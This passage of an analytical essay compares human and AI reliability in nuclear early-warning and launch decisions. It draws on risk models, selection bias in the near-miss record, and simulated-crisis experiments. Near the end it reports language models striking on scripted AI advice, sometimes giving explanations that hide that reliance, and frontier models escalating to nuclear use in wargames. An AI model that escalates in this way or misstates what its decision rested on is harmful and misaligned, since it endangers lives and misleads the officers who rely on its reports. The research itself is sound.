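- **False warnings.** Each of the seven yearly totals of possible threats, from 43 to 255, is equally likely. The number of threat assessments is zero with probability 4/7 and two with probability 3/7. The model applies these American figures to Russia as well.
- **Crises.** The most likely frequency is one in 50 years, which counts only the Cuban missile crisis, and the highest is three in 50. A crisis lasts 13 to 30 days.
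- **Time.** Officers take 3.5 minutes on average to resolve a warning, with a range for that average of one to six minutes. If the times follow an exponential distribution with mean y, the chance that a warning is still unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/y).
- **The decision to launch.** In the appendix, Barrett and colleagues take the formula above with n = 1 for calm periods, counting the 1995 rocket as the one trial. For a crisis they use n = 0.

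The results depend heavily on how much time leaders are assumed to have. If an apparent attack came from land-based missiles during a crisis, the model's best estimate is that American leaders would have about 20 minutes to decide, and only 0.3 percent of warnings would still be unresolved by then. For submarine-launched missiles, the best estimate is 3.25 minutes, and 40 percent would be unresolved. Russian leaders facing an apparent submarine attack have almost no time in the model, so nearly every such warning would still be unresolved when they had to decide.

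The results depend on whether leaders might launch on a false warning in calm times, as in the base case, or only during a crisis, as in the alternative.

| Assumption | Mean yearly probability | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong launch possible in calm periods and crises | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Wrong launch possible only in crises | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

Half of the average risk in the base case comes from ordinary times, and terrorism contributes little. If each side kept its missile submarines far from the other's coast, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent, because leaders would have longer to determine whether a warning was false. If both countries secretly took their forces off alert half the time, the median risk would fall to 0.5 percent. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to any single number.

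The decision to launch is the weakest input for a human baseline. In the model, leaders wrongly launch in response to an average of one in three of the most serious false warnings in calm periods and one in two in a crisis. These rates come almost entirely from the uniform prior. The only evidence is the 1995 rocket alarm, and Podvig now doubts that Yeltsin decided anything during it. Someone who thought leaders would launch one time in a hundred could use that rate instead, which would reduce the risk in calm periods by a factor of about 33.

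Barrett and colleagues also use the zero-event formula elsewhere in the tree, to estimate the chance that a threat assessment leads to a Missile Attack Conference. This has an odd effect. Fewer false warnings in the past mean fewer trials without that outcome, and so a higher estimated chance that the next one will go further. When they assumed fewer false warnings, the estimated risk fell by less than the number of warnings did. If a country fixed its faulty sensors, this method would rate its officers' judgment lower, even though the officers were the same. The formula also assumes that no warning has led to a Missile Attack Conference, which is hard to reconcile with their treatment of 1995 as equivalent to one.

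The model also doesn't match the historical record. In the model, a second type of sensor has normally confirmed a warning before it reaches a threat assessment, but the documents describe no such confirmation for the false alarms of June 1978, October and November 1979 and June 1980. Treating these alarms as two-sensor warnings makes it look as if officers coped with stronger evidence of attack than they faced.

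Other assumptions could make the model too optimistic. It covers only the paths to war that its designers thought of. The data are also old, because NORAD has not released false alarm rates since the mid-1980s.

Barrett and colleagues checked the result against the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, in which there was no such war. That record is good evidence only against yearly probabilities above 8 percent. Their means of 1 and 2 percent are consistent with it, but so is almost any smaller number. Fourteen more years without a wrong launch lower the limit to just under 6 percent.

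### Where the human disappears from the models

The two models measure different things, so Marsh's estimate for two independent sensors, one accidental war in about 19,500 years, doesn't necessarily contradict the other model's mean of 2 percent a year, or one in 50. Marsh covers only the American system in peacetime and calculates the expected wait for two false alarms to overlap, without estimating how likely a president would be to launch once they did.

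Marsh disagrees most clearly with Barrett and colleagues about submarines. Marsh finds that overlapping alarms about a submarine attack would occur only once in 58,400 years, because the missiles' shorter flight leaves less time for a second alarm. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, submarines are a large part of the danger, because a shorter flight also leaves people less time to discover a mistake. Both calculations are correct given their assumptions, but Marsh's does not include whether people would catch the mistake.

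Marsh's rate of one alarm a year also needs a small correction, because Marsh divided six conferences by six years although the table covers seven. Including Odom's extra conference would bring the rate back to one a year.

A crisis could weaken the two-sensor rule that Marsh's long wait depends on. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair's account that NORAD gave strategic intelligence the same weight as the satellites and the radars, and that any two of the three justified high confidence. In a tense week, the political situation could count as one of the two, so a single false alarm could be enough to justify high confidence. NORAD also considered treating an unexplained sensor failure in a crisis as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it.

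Earlier modelers left human judgment out of their models. Bernard Bereanu, whose work Marsh reviews, modeled the American and Soviet warning and launch systems as a loop in which a false alarm on one side automatically set off both arsenals. Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey assumed automatic retaliation whenever an alarm lasted past the point at which unlaunched missiles would be lost. They also counted every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, which Marsh rejects because NORAD did not count them that way. In 1986 they and Michael Wallace estimated how often a serious false alarm would remain unresolved during a crisis. According to Barrett and colleagues, that estimate stopped at the point where a leader would be under great pressure to launch, and it did not include the probability of the crisis itself.

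| Model | What people do when a false warning persists |
|---|---|
| Bereanu | Nothing; the launch is automatic |
| Sennott and Crissey | Nothing; retaliation is automatic once time runs out |
| Marsh | The president may launch, with no probability given |
| Wallace and co-authors | The estimate stops before the decision |
| Barrett and colleagues | Launch one time in three in calm periods and one in two in a crisis, on average, almost entirely from the prior |

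None of the five measured how often people make the final mistake. An advocate of AI who quoted a yearly risk of 1 or 2 percent as the human failure rate would be comparing AI with an assumed rate of human error.

### How many trials an AI would need

The same arithmetic applies to a machine. If an AI endorsed one false warning in a thousand, it would get through n independent warnings without an error with probability 0.999ⁿ. This falls below 5 percent at

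n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

It takes about 3,000 error-free trials to support, with 95 percent confidence, an error rate below one in a thousand. If one error occurs, it takes about 4,700 trials. Supporting a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials, so a rate below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 error-free trials.

People have not met this standard either. Their record of 999 possible threats without a wrong launch supports only the claim that their rate of wrong launches is below 0.3 percent. Including the routine conferences would lower that limit to well under one in a thousand, but only by adding thousands of easy cases. A developer could lower the limit for an AI in the same way, by filling the test with sunlit clouds that any program would reject.

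An AI could collect trials by judging real warnings alongside the officers, with nobody acting on its answers. Collecting 3,000 trials would take almost twelve years at the 1983 rate of 255 possible threats a year, or 3,000 years at one threat assessment a year. The developers could not change the system substantially during that time, because the new version would need its own trials. The human record has the same problem, since the rules changed after 1980 and new crews replace old ones.

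Simulation is much faster, but 3,000 simulated warnings may amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent trials. Suppose testers write 30 scenarios and produce 100 variations of each by changing the time of day or the number of missiles. If the AI handles all the variations of a scenario in the same way, the testers have only 30 independent trials, and a perfect score puts the upper bound on its error rate at about 9 percent. The scenarios would also have to resemble future warnings. A tester in 1978 might well have thought of sunlight on clouds, but probably not of a failing circuit that wrote 2s in place of zeros.

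### Missed attacks

Everything so far concerns false warnings. For missed attacks the number of human trials is zero, because there has never been a nuclear missile attack on the United States or the Soviet Union for warning officers to miss. With n = 0 the formula gives a mean of 50 percent and an upper bound of 95 percent, exactly what the uniform prior assumed before anyone looked at the record. (Marsh calls a missed attack a Type I error and a wrong launch a Type II error. Analysts who start from the assumption that there is no attack use the labels the other way round.)

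Soviet missile tests come closest to filling the gap. NORAD monitored these launches, so in principle it could work out how often its sensors missed one. But officers were right to judge that a test launch was not an attack, so success on tests is some evidence of how well NORAD detected launches, but not of whether officers would have believed a real attack.

The alarms of June 1980 give reason for doubt. Hart and Goldwater noted what seemed to be "an air of confusion" after the controllers recognized that the data were false. They asked whether any checklist could cover every scenario, and whether training gave controllers the right balance between following a checklist and using their own judgment. Nobody knows how the crews would have handled a real attack in those minutes.

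This gap also limits what we can conclude from the improvement after 1980. Officers stopped sending false warnings on to a threat assessment, apparently because the rules now required confirmation from the sensor site. The stricter rule could also delay or stop a true warning, for example if the site had lost communications or been destroyed. Because there was no attack in either period, the counts cannot show whether people became less prone to error overall or became less likely to pass on a false warning but more likely to miss a real attack.

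## Why the known near misses are not a fair sample

Because the counts include few hard cases and no real attacks, people who compare humans with machines often rely on the famous close calls. But the public knows only the close calls that humanity survived, that somebody disclosed and that writers thought worth retelling. This filtering causes selection bias, the distortion that arises when the cases we can see differ systematically from those we cannot. Some of the filters make people look better than they are, and others make them look worse.

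### The wars that left no historians

Imagine two worlds that each receive twenty serious false warnings during a cold war. Leaders in the careful world turn one such warning in 1,000 into a wrong launch, and leaders in the careless world turn one in twenty. The chance of getting through all twenty without a launch is

- careful world: 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98
- careless world: 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If a wrong launch leaves no historians alive, about a third of careless worlds still have historians. Their records match those of the careful worlds, with twenty false warnings and no wrong launches, although their leaders were fifty times more likely to make the fatal mistake. Judging people only by surviving records makes them look safer than they are, because the failures are missing.

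*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) works out a version of this effect for natural disasters such as supervolcanoes. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) develops it further. The "shadow" is the set of past disasters that can't be found in the record because they would have left no observers.

Let P be the probability of a catastrophe in some past period, and Q the probability that humanity survives it. People are around to look back if the catastrophe didn't happen (probability 1 − P) or if it happened and they survived (probability PQ). The probability that survivors find a catastrophe in their past is therefore

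PQ / (1 − P + PQ),

which is never more than P. Dividing P by this number gives what Ćirković and colleagues call the overconfidence parameter,

η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q.

Ćirković and colleagues give the example of a huge eruption with P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1. Survivors would find such an eruption in their past only one time in eleven, so η is 5.5, and they conclude that the real probability is 5.5 times the initial estimate. As Q approaches zero, η grows without limit, and they argue that history then gives no basis for confidence about the risk.

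*Anthropic Shadow* is mainly about natural hazards, and the selection effect it describes is probably much weaker for nuclear war. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* points out that a nuclear war would be unlikely to kill everyone. If the chance of war had been 0.2 and the chance that historians survived to record it 0.9, the true chance of war would be only about 1.09 times the chance inferred from the historical record (η ≈ 1.09).

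*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) makes a more basic objection, which holds even if nobody could survive a launch. The argument for a large correction omits the evidence that survival itself provides. Careful and careless worlds that survive have identical records, but a careful world is more likely to survive. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should therefore lower the probability of the careless world to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.98), or 27 percent, on learning that there was no launch.

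The same reasoning applies to eruptions. Suppose that each of n periods had an eruption with unknown probability p, that people had a chance q of surviving each one, and that the survivors find k eruptions in their past. The probability of this record is proportional to

pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ qᵏ.

The last factor doesn't contain p, so it doesn't affect which value of p best fits the record. That value is k/n, as it would be for coin tosses. The general model in *Anthropic Shadow* has the same form. With the uniform prior that Ćirković and colleagues assume, the observed frequency is also the most probable value.

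If we already knew that the chance of an eruption was one half, the figure of 5.5 would measure how far survivors' records understate it. It doesn't follow that survivors who find eruptions in one period out of eleven should multiply that frequency by 5.5. Thomas imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history and would have existed whatever happened here. The Martian and a human historian have the same evidence about eruptions, so they should reach the same estimate.

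Thomas makes the contested assumption that ordinary reasoning about chance still works when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist. Some theories of how to reason about one's own existence complicate that assumption. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* applies the two best-known theories to a Cold War that carried either a 99 percent or a 10 percent risk of extinction, with both equally likely at the start. Under either theory, survivors should assign only a 1.1 percent probability to the risk having been 99 percent.

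Even people who know the subject often make this mistake. In *Anthropics made easy?*, Armstrong reports that five of the seven people he asked at or around an effective altruism conference failed to see that surviving the Cold War is evidence that it was less dangerous.

Thomas's argument is more convincing for estimating human error, so the earlier formulas for a run of false warnings without a launch need no extra correction for survival. But survival is fairly weak evidence of a low error rate. In the example, cutting the error rate by a factor of fifty less than tripled the chance of survival.

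### What governments disclose

Secrecy distorts the record of near misses in the way that people wrongly think survival does. Thomas describes a woman who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches no small fish, but she can't infer from this how many there are, because the size of the holes has nothing to do with what is in the pond. Likewise, we can infer little from a state's secrecy rules about how often its officers make mistakes.

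Bennett's *Historical Case Study* lists known incidents that could have led to accidental or unauthorized nuclear use. Most involve the United States, partly because it has had the weapons longest and partly because it has declassified more documents than any other state. The Soviet cases are known mainly from American intelligence and from memoirs published after the Soviet Union collapsed. Researchers know least about the other nuclear states, some of which have weaker warning systems and less time to decide.

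The same gap appears in *Too Close for Comfort*, a report from Chatham House, a London research institute. Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) list thirteen cases of near nuclear use from 1962 to 2002, none involving China, France or North Korea. They warn against concluding that China and North Korea have had no such incidents. France has had accidents and close calls, and Pelopidas (2019) discusses them in *France nuclear command control and communications*, along with the obstacles to checking claims about the French system.

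A count by country would therefore make American officers look like the most error-prone in the world. Within any country, hiding mistakes makes the people who made them look better than they are, and Bennett notes that those involved have incentives to underreport near misses. Occasionally they have a reason to exaggerate, as Yeltsin may have done when he announced that he had used his nuclear suitcase. Secrecy also hides good judgment. If a Chinese or Pakistani officer has calmly dismissed a frightening false alarm, outsiders have probably never heard of it.

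A near miss can go unrecognized even when the documents describing it are public. Scott Sagan, who found several American near misses through archives, interviews and Freedom of Information Act requests, thought they were probably only a small fraction of the total.

Delays in declassification can also create a false trend. Suppose a country has ten near misses every decade, of which only one becomes public within thirty years and six are public after that. Its public record would show six near misses for an older decade and one for a recent decade, as if its officers had become six times more careful. American nuclear weapons accidents seem to have become rarer. This improvement may be real, but Bennett raises the possibility that newer accidents are still classified.

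### Heroes and routine dismissals

Tegmark (2015), in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, writes that there might already have been a global nuclear war without the heroic acts of people such as Arkhipov and Petrov, and that a computer in Petrov's place would have followed protocol. This is true of a computer programmed to do so, but a designer could also have programmed it to compare the warning with the satellite's raw picture, as Petrov's crew did.

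Even careful scholars tend to favor the dramatic version. The surviving testimony about B-59 is far less clear about Arkhipov's role than Bennett's account, which says that he persuaded Savitsky to surface and was reportedly the only one of the three officers who at first argued against preparing the torpedo.

Lewis and colleagues conclude that individuals, "often in disobedience of protocol", have prevented disaster several times. But they selected cases partly to study human judgment. They left out the Berlin crisis of 1961 because the evidence suggested that deliberate hedging by both sides, rather than misperception, had driven the escalation. Their cases illustrate how prudent judgment prevented disaster, but a sample chosen this way can't be used to estimate how often it does.

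An officer who breaks the rules and turns out to be right may give interviews about it for decades, but if he is wrong and no lasting harm results, he and his superiors have good reason to keep quiet. Suppose officers depart from procedure 100 times and are right 60 times. If half of the good decisions become public but only one in twenty of the bad ones do, the record will contain 30 successes and 2 failures. Disobedience will appear to work 94 percent of the time, when the true figure is 60 percent.

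Favoring stories with heroes makes human judgment look better than it was, but leaving out routine work makes it look worse. NORAD held nearly a thousand display conferences on possible threats in seven years, and the officers who correctly ended almost all of them are unknown to the public. Suppose a historian's ten most gripping cases include three bad human decisions, an error rate of 30 percent. If those ten cases came from 1,000 warnings and officers handled the rest correctly, the rate is 0.3 percent. Using 30 percent as the human baseline would overstate human error a hundredfold and make an AI look that much better by comparison.

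### Judging closeness after the fact

Everyone who studies a near miss knows how it ended. A reader who knows that a faulty circuit produced the missile counts of June 1980 can easily think that any competent officer would have doubted them. This gives officers too little credit for being right and too much blame for hesitating. But knowing that no war followed can also make a reckless decision look sensible.

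Participants may also misjudge the danger. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Bennett counts twelve incidents in the crisis that could have led to unintended or unauthorized nuclear use, and notes that Kennedy could not have known about many of them, including the one on B-59. Kennedy's estimate may have been roughly right, but he made it without some of the evidence that historians now use.

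Bennett also shows why better documents will not settle the question for B-59. If one officer in three opposed preparing the torpedo, the chance of firing was not necessarily one in three or two in three, because Arkhipov might usually have won such arguments. A historian would also need to know how close the other submarines came to considering using their torpedoes, and how American commanders would have responded to an explosion.

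### Danger, resilience or luck

The same record supports opposite conclusions. Lewis and colleagues take it as evidence that the risk of inadvertent nuclear use is higher than widely believed and that the world has been lucky. Sagan reached a similarly troubling conclusion about the American system in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He argued that complicated, tightly connected systems fail in ways their designers do not foresee, that extra safeguards sometimes cause failures, and that organizations learn poorly from events that embarrass them.

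Tertrais (2017), in *"On The Brink"—Really?*, argues that no incident since the Second World War came close to nuclear war, and credits human prudence and the safeguards around the weapons. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, is also skeptical of alarm. He points to the many crises that passed without nuclear use, and suggests that the Cuban missile crisis was arguably the last real threat of thermonuclear war.

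In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, Pelopidas (2017) warns that people are overconfident about how well leaders can control a nuclear crisis. He disputes the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution, and calls for research that takes luck seriously. Pelopidas also co-wrote *Too Close for Comfort*, so his emphasis on luck is not independent support for that report's conclusion.

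Part of the disagreement comes from combining two questions: how often false warnings arise, and how reliably something stops them from escalating. A long list of near misses is mostly evidence of how often they arise. A comparison between people and an AI that would face the same warnings depends only on how reliably each would stop them.

Researchers could learn more by recording how far each event got. Suppose three independent checks stand between a false warning and a launch, and each fails one time in ten. Out of twenty false warnings, we would expect two to pass the first check and 0.2 to pass the second as well. If three passed both, it would be hard to believe that the checks were that reliable and independent, since the chance of three or more doing so would be about one in 1,000. A count of twenty near misses and no launches would not reveal this problem.

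By this standard, the American conferences support Tertrais's view, at least for peacetime between 1977 and 1983, because only a handful of warnings reached the second stage and none reached the third. On B-59, the only barrier was the judgment of a few exhausted officers, which fits the more alarming view. Both findings can be correct because they concern different systems under different conditions.

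A similar test for luck is whether what prevented disaster would still have been there if an incidental detail had changed. In June 1980, the sensors would have shown no launches whatever number the faulty circuit produced. In 1983, Petrov was reassured by the small number of missiles reported, which was a matter of luck.

### How people learn from a lucky escape

In a 2008 paper, the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley reported an experiment on how people judge near misses. The participants, who included NASA employees, read about a manager running an unmanned spacecraft mission who had skipped some checks under time pressure. One group read that the mission went well, another that a design flaw caused a problem but chance saved the mission, and a third that the flaw destroyed it.

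The manager made the same decisions in every version. Participants judged him about as favorably after the lucky escape as after the clean success, and much less favorably after the failure. In a second experiment, participants decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through a storm. Those who knew that earlier drives in bad conditions had ended harmlessly were more willing to take the risk, even though everyone had the same information about the odds of damage.

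The way a near miss is described can reverse its effect on how much risk people take. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin published work in 2012 that used scenarios about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water drilling. People took more risks after a near miss if they interpreted it as a disaster that did not happen, but more precautions if they interpreted it as one that almost happened.

This helps explain why nuclear near misses could make some officials complacent and others careful. *What Luck Has to Do With It* (Kalanyos) finds that experiences of nuclear luck can lead to more cautious behavior, which would make sense if those leaders thought disaster had almost happened. *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022) draws on research into risk perception to argue that successive governments may fail to act on a threat that seldom materializes. The experiments used hypothetical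 scenarios and games, so they cannot show how strong either effect is in a command post.

The known near misses do illustrate a mistake evaluators can make, which is judging a decision by its outcome. A reviewer who does this will give an officer credit for luck, and could approve an AI after a trial in which it misread a warning and someone happened to notice in time.

### The short list of AI errors

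*Too Close for Comfort* lists thirteen cases, and the list of nuclear near misses caused by AI is empty, but the lists cover such different periods that comparing them proves nothing about whether human or AI judgment is safer.

Thirteen cases in forty years is about one every three years. Suppose that AI had taken over the same work three years ago and was exactly as dangerous as the old arrangement. If cases occur at random, we would expect 0.98 of them in that time, and the chance of having none would be

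e^(−0.98) ≈ 0.38.

If only one case in ten became public within three years, the chance of seeing no public cases would rise to 91 percent. For an AI ten times as dangerous, that chance would still be 38 percent.

Human and AI failures are also recorded differently. Historians have spent decades collecting human cases from archives, memoirs and interviews. They have hardly any cases of AI in nuclear command to collect, because the public doesn't know which states use it for which tasks. Outside the military, much of the evidence of AI failure comes from tests designed to provoke it. Comparing a long list of those failures with a short list of officers' mistakes on duty would unfairly favor people, just as comparing the long human record with the sparse one for AI in nuclear command would unfairly favor AI.

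Many entries on the "human" list began with machine faults, including the alarms of June 1980 and Petrov's alarm. No one can compile a complete list of the older machines' errors, because NORAD's records have a gap before June 1980.

### Building a fairer sample

Researchers should decide which events count before they look at how the events ended. Bennett's written criteria, which are a useful start, include any false alert that raised the readiness of nuclear forces and any false warning that reached high-level leaders. His list omits the alarms of June 1980, which meet the first criterion because bomber crews started their engines. It also omits Petrov's alarm, which apparently reached the General Staff. Bennett describes his effort as preliminary, and the omissions show how easily a list assembled from well-known cases can leave out events that meet its own criteria. It is safer to start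 from a log, such as a record of every display conference between two dates, and apply the criteria to each entry.

A log would also include the dismissed warnings. Bennett recommends studying "negative cases", in which leaders might have considered using nuclear weapons but apparently did not. The equivalent here is a warning that looked much like a famous one but led to no further action. Researchers with security clearances could study a random sample of 100 of the 999 possible threats, instead of all of them, and release only the totals. If none of the 100 involved a bad decision, the formula used earlier would put the share of bad decisions below about 3 percent, with 95 percent probability.

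To limit hindsight, the people who score each decision should see only the part of the file that predates it. They should not know whether the warning was false, and the set of cases should include real missile launches and exercises. Two people should score each case separately and report how often they agree. The method works best for obscure cases, because experts would recognize Petrov's alarm even without names and dates, as would a language model trained on accounts of it.

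No procedure can recover every missing event. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Researchers can treat two lists of near misses in the same way. Bennett's list of possible accidental or unauthorized use has fourteen entries. The list by Lewis and colleagues has eleven if its three entries from the Cuban missile crisis count as one. Seven entries match, if we also treat the two lists' different incidents from the 1973 Middle East war as a match. The estimated total is

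14 × 11 / 7 = 22.

The two lists together contain eighteen different entries, so this method suggests that only four are missing. That is almost certainly too low. The method assumes that the lists are independent, but both rely on much of the same published history, and an incident that a government has kept entirely secret could not appear on either.

It is more honest to report a result under several assumptions about what is missing. The table uses an invented record of twenty serious false warnings, including two that people handled badly.

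| Assumption about missing warnings | Bad decisions / all warnings | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None are missing | 2 / 20 | 10% |
| 20 are missing, all handled well | 2 / 40 | 5% |
| 20 are missing, and officials hid 10 bad decisions among them | 12 / 40 | 30% |
| 200 are missing, all handled well | 2 / 220 | 0.9% |
| 200 are missing, 10 of them handled badly | 12 / 220 | 5.5% |

An AI that handled 7 percent of the same warnings badly would do better than people in two of these rows and worse in the other three. Researchers would need the logs to tell which row is closest to the truth, because further accounts of the twenty known cases would not show it.

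## Experiments with people and AI models in simulated crises

Experiments avoid the gaps in the historical record because researchers decide who receives a warning and keep every answer, including the unremarkable ones. They can also put many people in a situation few real leaders have faced, being told that missiles are on the way. However, experiments are less realistic because nobody dies when a volunteer decides to launch.

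### Playing the president

In *The Nuclear Biscuit*, a virtual-reality simulation, the participant takes the oath as president and then learns that a nuclear strike is approaching. Advisers offer three options, and the participant has a few minutes to choose one before the incoming warheads can destroy the American land-based missiles. The simulation ends when a military aide displays the launch codes, and it doesn't show what happens next.

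The political scientist Sharon Weiner and the researcher Moritz Kütt designed the simulation and used it for one experiment and two controlled observations. They ran the sessions between September and December 2021 with Princeton students and policy professionals from Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (SGS).

Two-thirds of participants chose to launch, even when they had heard that the alarm might be false. This figure comes from a podcast interview with Weiner, Everyday Ambassador's *Inside the Nuclear Decision*. In ISPR's *’15 minutes to save the world’*, a press report from the time of the sessions, Kütt said that "only very few decided not to respond". The podcast figure implies that a third held back, which is far more than "very few", though the two statements may cover different groups of participants.

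Barrett and colleagues had to assume a launch rate of one in two during a crisis, whereas these sessions provide an observed rate. Two-thirds of participants launched when told of an attack, but the simulation gives them little means of finding out whether the attack is real. If participants cannot tell true warnings from false ones, the launch rate measures how willing they are to retaliate, not how well they judge warnings.

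Weiner and Kütt instead argue that the results cast doubt on whether a president would weigh costs and consequences as expected under American nuclear policy. In the podcast, Weiner describes participants falling back on familiar phrases and on the goal of protecting the missiles. *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) provides transcripts of what participants did and of the interviews afterwards. Other researchers could use them to count how many participants asked whether the warning was real, which bears more directly on human error than the number who launched.

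The list of options may also have raised the launch rate. Weiner later ran a survey experiment in which some people chose only among nuclear strikes with different death tolls, while others had an explicit option not to launch. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports that more people declined to launch when they saw that option. Many of them would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. A president is always free to refuse, but some people apparently don't think of refusing unless it is on the list. An AI that drafted the list but assessed no warnings could therefore still change the rate of wrong launches.

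### Surveys about using the bomb first

Most experiments on nuclear decisions are surveys about starting a nuclear attack, so participants don't have to judge whether a warning of an attack is real. In 2017 the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published a survey in which Americans read about a fictional war with Iran. About 56 percent approved of a nuclear strike that would save 20,000 American soldiers and kill 100,000 Iranian civilians. When the strike would kill two million civilians, approval fell only to about 48 percent.

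*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), by a group that includes the psychologist Paul Slovic, varied this scenario. The 2,957 participants were American adults who take online surveys for a small payment, with nearly equal numbers of men and women and of Democrats and Republicans. Each read one of fourteen versions. The expected American losses in the ground war ranged from 100 to 40,000 soldiers or were omitted, and the bomb would kill either 100,000 or two million civilians. In every version, the United States would win the war even without the bomb.

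Support for the bomb rose with the number of soldiers at risk. Support was already considerable at 100 soldiers, and lower when the text mentioned only political tension and public opposition. Participants were more willing to use the bomb to cut losses from 8,000 to zero than from 20,000 to 12,000, although both save 8,000 soldiers. Those who favored harsh policies at home, such as the death penalty, were more likely to choose the bomb.

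Later in the survey, participants chose again, this time among the ground war and both bombs. More picked the smaller bomb, which would kill 100,000. Slovic and his colleagues explain this as a comparison effect, in which a terrible option looks acceptable next to a worse one. That explanation fits participants who had turned down the smaller bomb and accepted it only when the larger one was also an option. It is less convincing for those who had first seen only the larger bomb, because for them the smaller one was a new option that killed far fewer people.

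None of these percentages can serve as a rate of wrong launches, because the participants had no false report to detect and approving a first strike for the sake of soldiers is a moral and political judgment. Pooling more surveys would not produce such a rate. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *People’s Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, screened 18,505 search results and found 256 suitable studies published since the Cold War. They describe a field that still consists mostly of scattered, one-off studies, with only some signs of a coordinated research program.

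### When the AI adviser is wrong

One student's survey experiment comes much closer to Petrov's situation. Its 113 participants worked through five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they saw 25 early-warning indicators and had a minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

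A control group saw only the indicators. Two other groups also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from a language model trained on military data, though the experimenter had written the results in advance. One of these groups saw sensible assessments in all four practice crises, while the other saw an absurd alarm in one of them. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the assessment put the chance of a launch at 67 percent and recommended a strike.

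| Group | Share that struck first in the fifth crisis | Number of people that fits the percentage |
|---|---|---|
| No AI adviser | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| AI adviser that had always been sensible | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| AI adviser that had already failed once | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

The last column is inferred, but these are the only group sizes that produce the three percentages and add up to 113. The groups were small, so the estimates are imprecise. By a standard method, the 95 percent interval is roughly 3 to 23 percent for the group without an adviser and 19 to 48 percent for the group with the reliable one. The adviser very probably made people more willing to strike, but it is unclear whether it doubled the rate or increased it tenfold.

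The effect could be smaller at a real command post, because about 68 percent of participants reported no significant relevant expertise and officers facing a real war might check more carefully. It could also be larger, because officers might have worked with a system for years, while these participants had seen it succeed only four times. The participants could also read all 25 indicators themselves, which would be impossible with thousands of data streams.

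The experiment doesn't fully support the label "automation bias", because no group received the same bad advice from a human expert. People might have followed a general's advice just as readily. The experiment also concerns a strike before an expected attack, whereas Petrov's computer reported missiles already in flight.

Because the experiment measures what people do when the AI is wrong, it doesn't establish whether people are safer without one. Suppose that a reliable adviser raises a false alarm in a share *a* of harmless crises, and that when it correctly reports low risk, only 2 percent of people strike. The share of harmless crises that end in a strike is then

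0.314a + 0.02(1 − a).

This is lower than the 8.8 percent for unaided people when a is below about 23 percent. An adviser that people trust too much can therefore still reduce wrong launches if it is rarely wrong. The 2 percent is invented, but this conclusion doesn't depend on its exact value. The experiment did not test the opposite failure, an adviser that reports low risk before a real attack.

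A single failure during practice brought the strike rate back to the control group's level. This is encouraging for training, though one failure in four warnings would be a terrible record for a real system. Officers whose system failed once in a thousand warnings might never see a failure, so trainers would have to stage them. How long the lesson lasts is unknown, because participants faced the decisive crisis in the same session.

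Two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, completed the same survey ten times per group. Without the adviser, neither struck in the fifth crisis. With the reliable adviser, GPT-3.5 struck nine times out of ten and GPT-4 four times. In five of GPT-3.5's nine strikes, its written explanation cited the warning data but not the adviser. A human officer relying on such an explanation could not tell that one AI had followed another.

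GPT-4 struck four times in ten, which is too small a sample to distinguish it from people. The 95 percent interval for its strike rate runs from about 17 to 69 percent. Both models are also several generations old.

### Frontier models in nuclear crises

Three studies from 2026 tested newer models on nuclear decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met in six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions covered thirty steps, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time.

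Payne found that the models readily crossed the nuclear threshold, although full strategic attacks were rare. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when losing badly. At most, models reduced the level of violence.

Results differed sharply between games with and without deadlines. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games against other models without a deadline and a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75 percent with one, and it became far more willing to use nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at the deadline. Each model played only twelve games against the others, and the games with deadlines used different crises, so time pressure may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, decisions at a warning post always have a deadline, so tests without one could give a badly wrong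 picture of how a model would behave there.

One feature of Payne's game resembles a false warning. The program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident or an unauthorized act. Only that model was informed of the change, so its opponent had to decide whether the escalation was deliberate. This is closer to the problem Perroots faced when Soviet forces went on alert in 1983 than to Petrov's, because the event was real and only the intention was in doubt.

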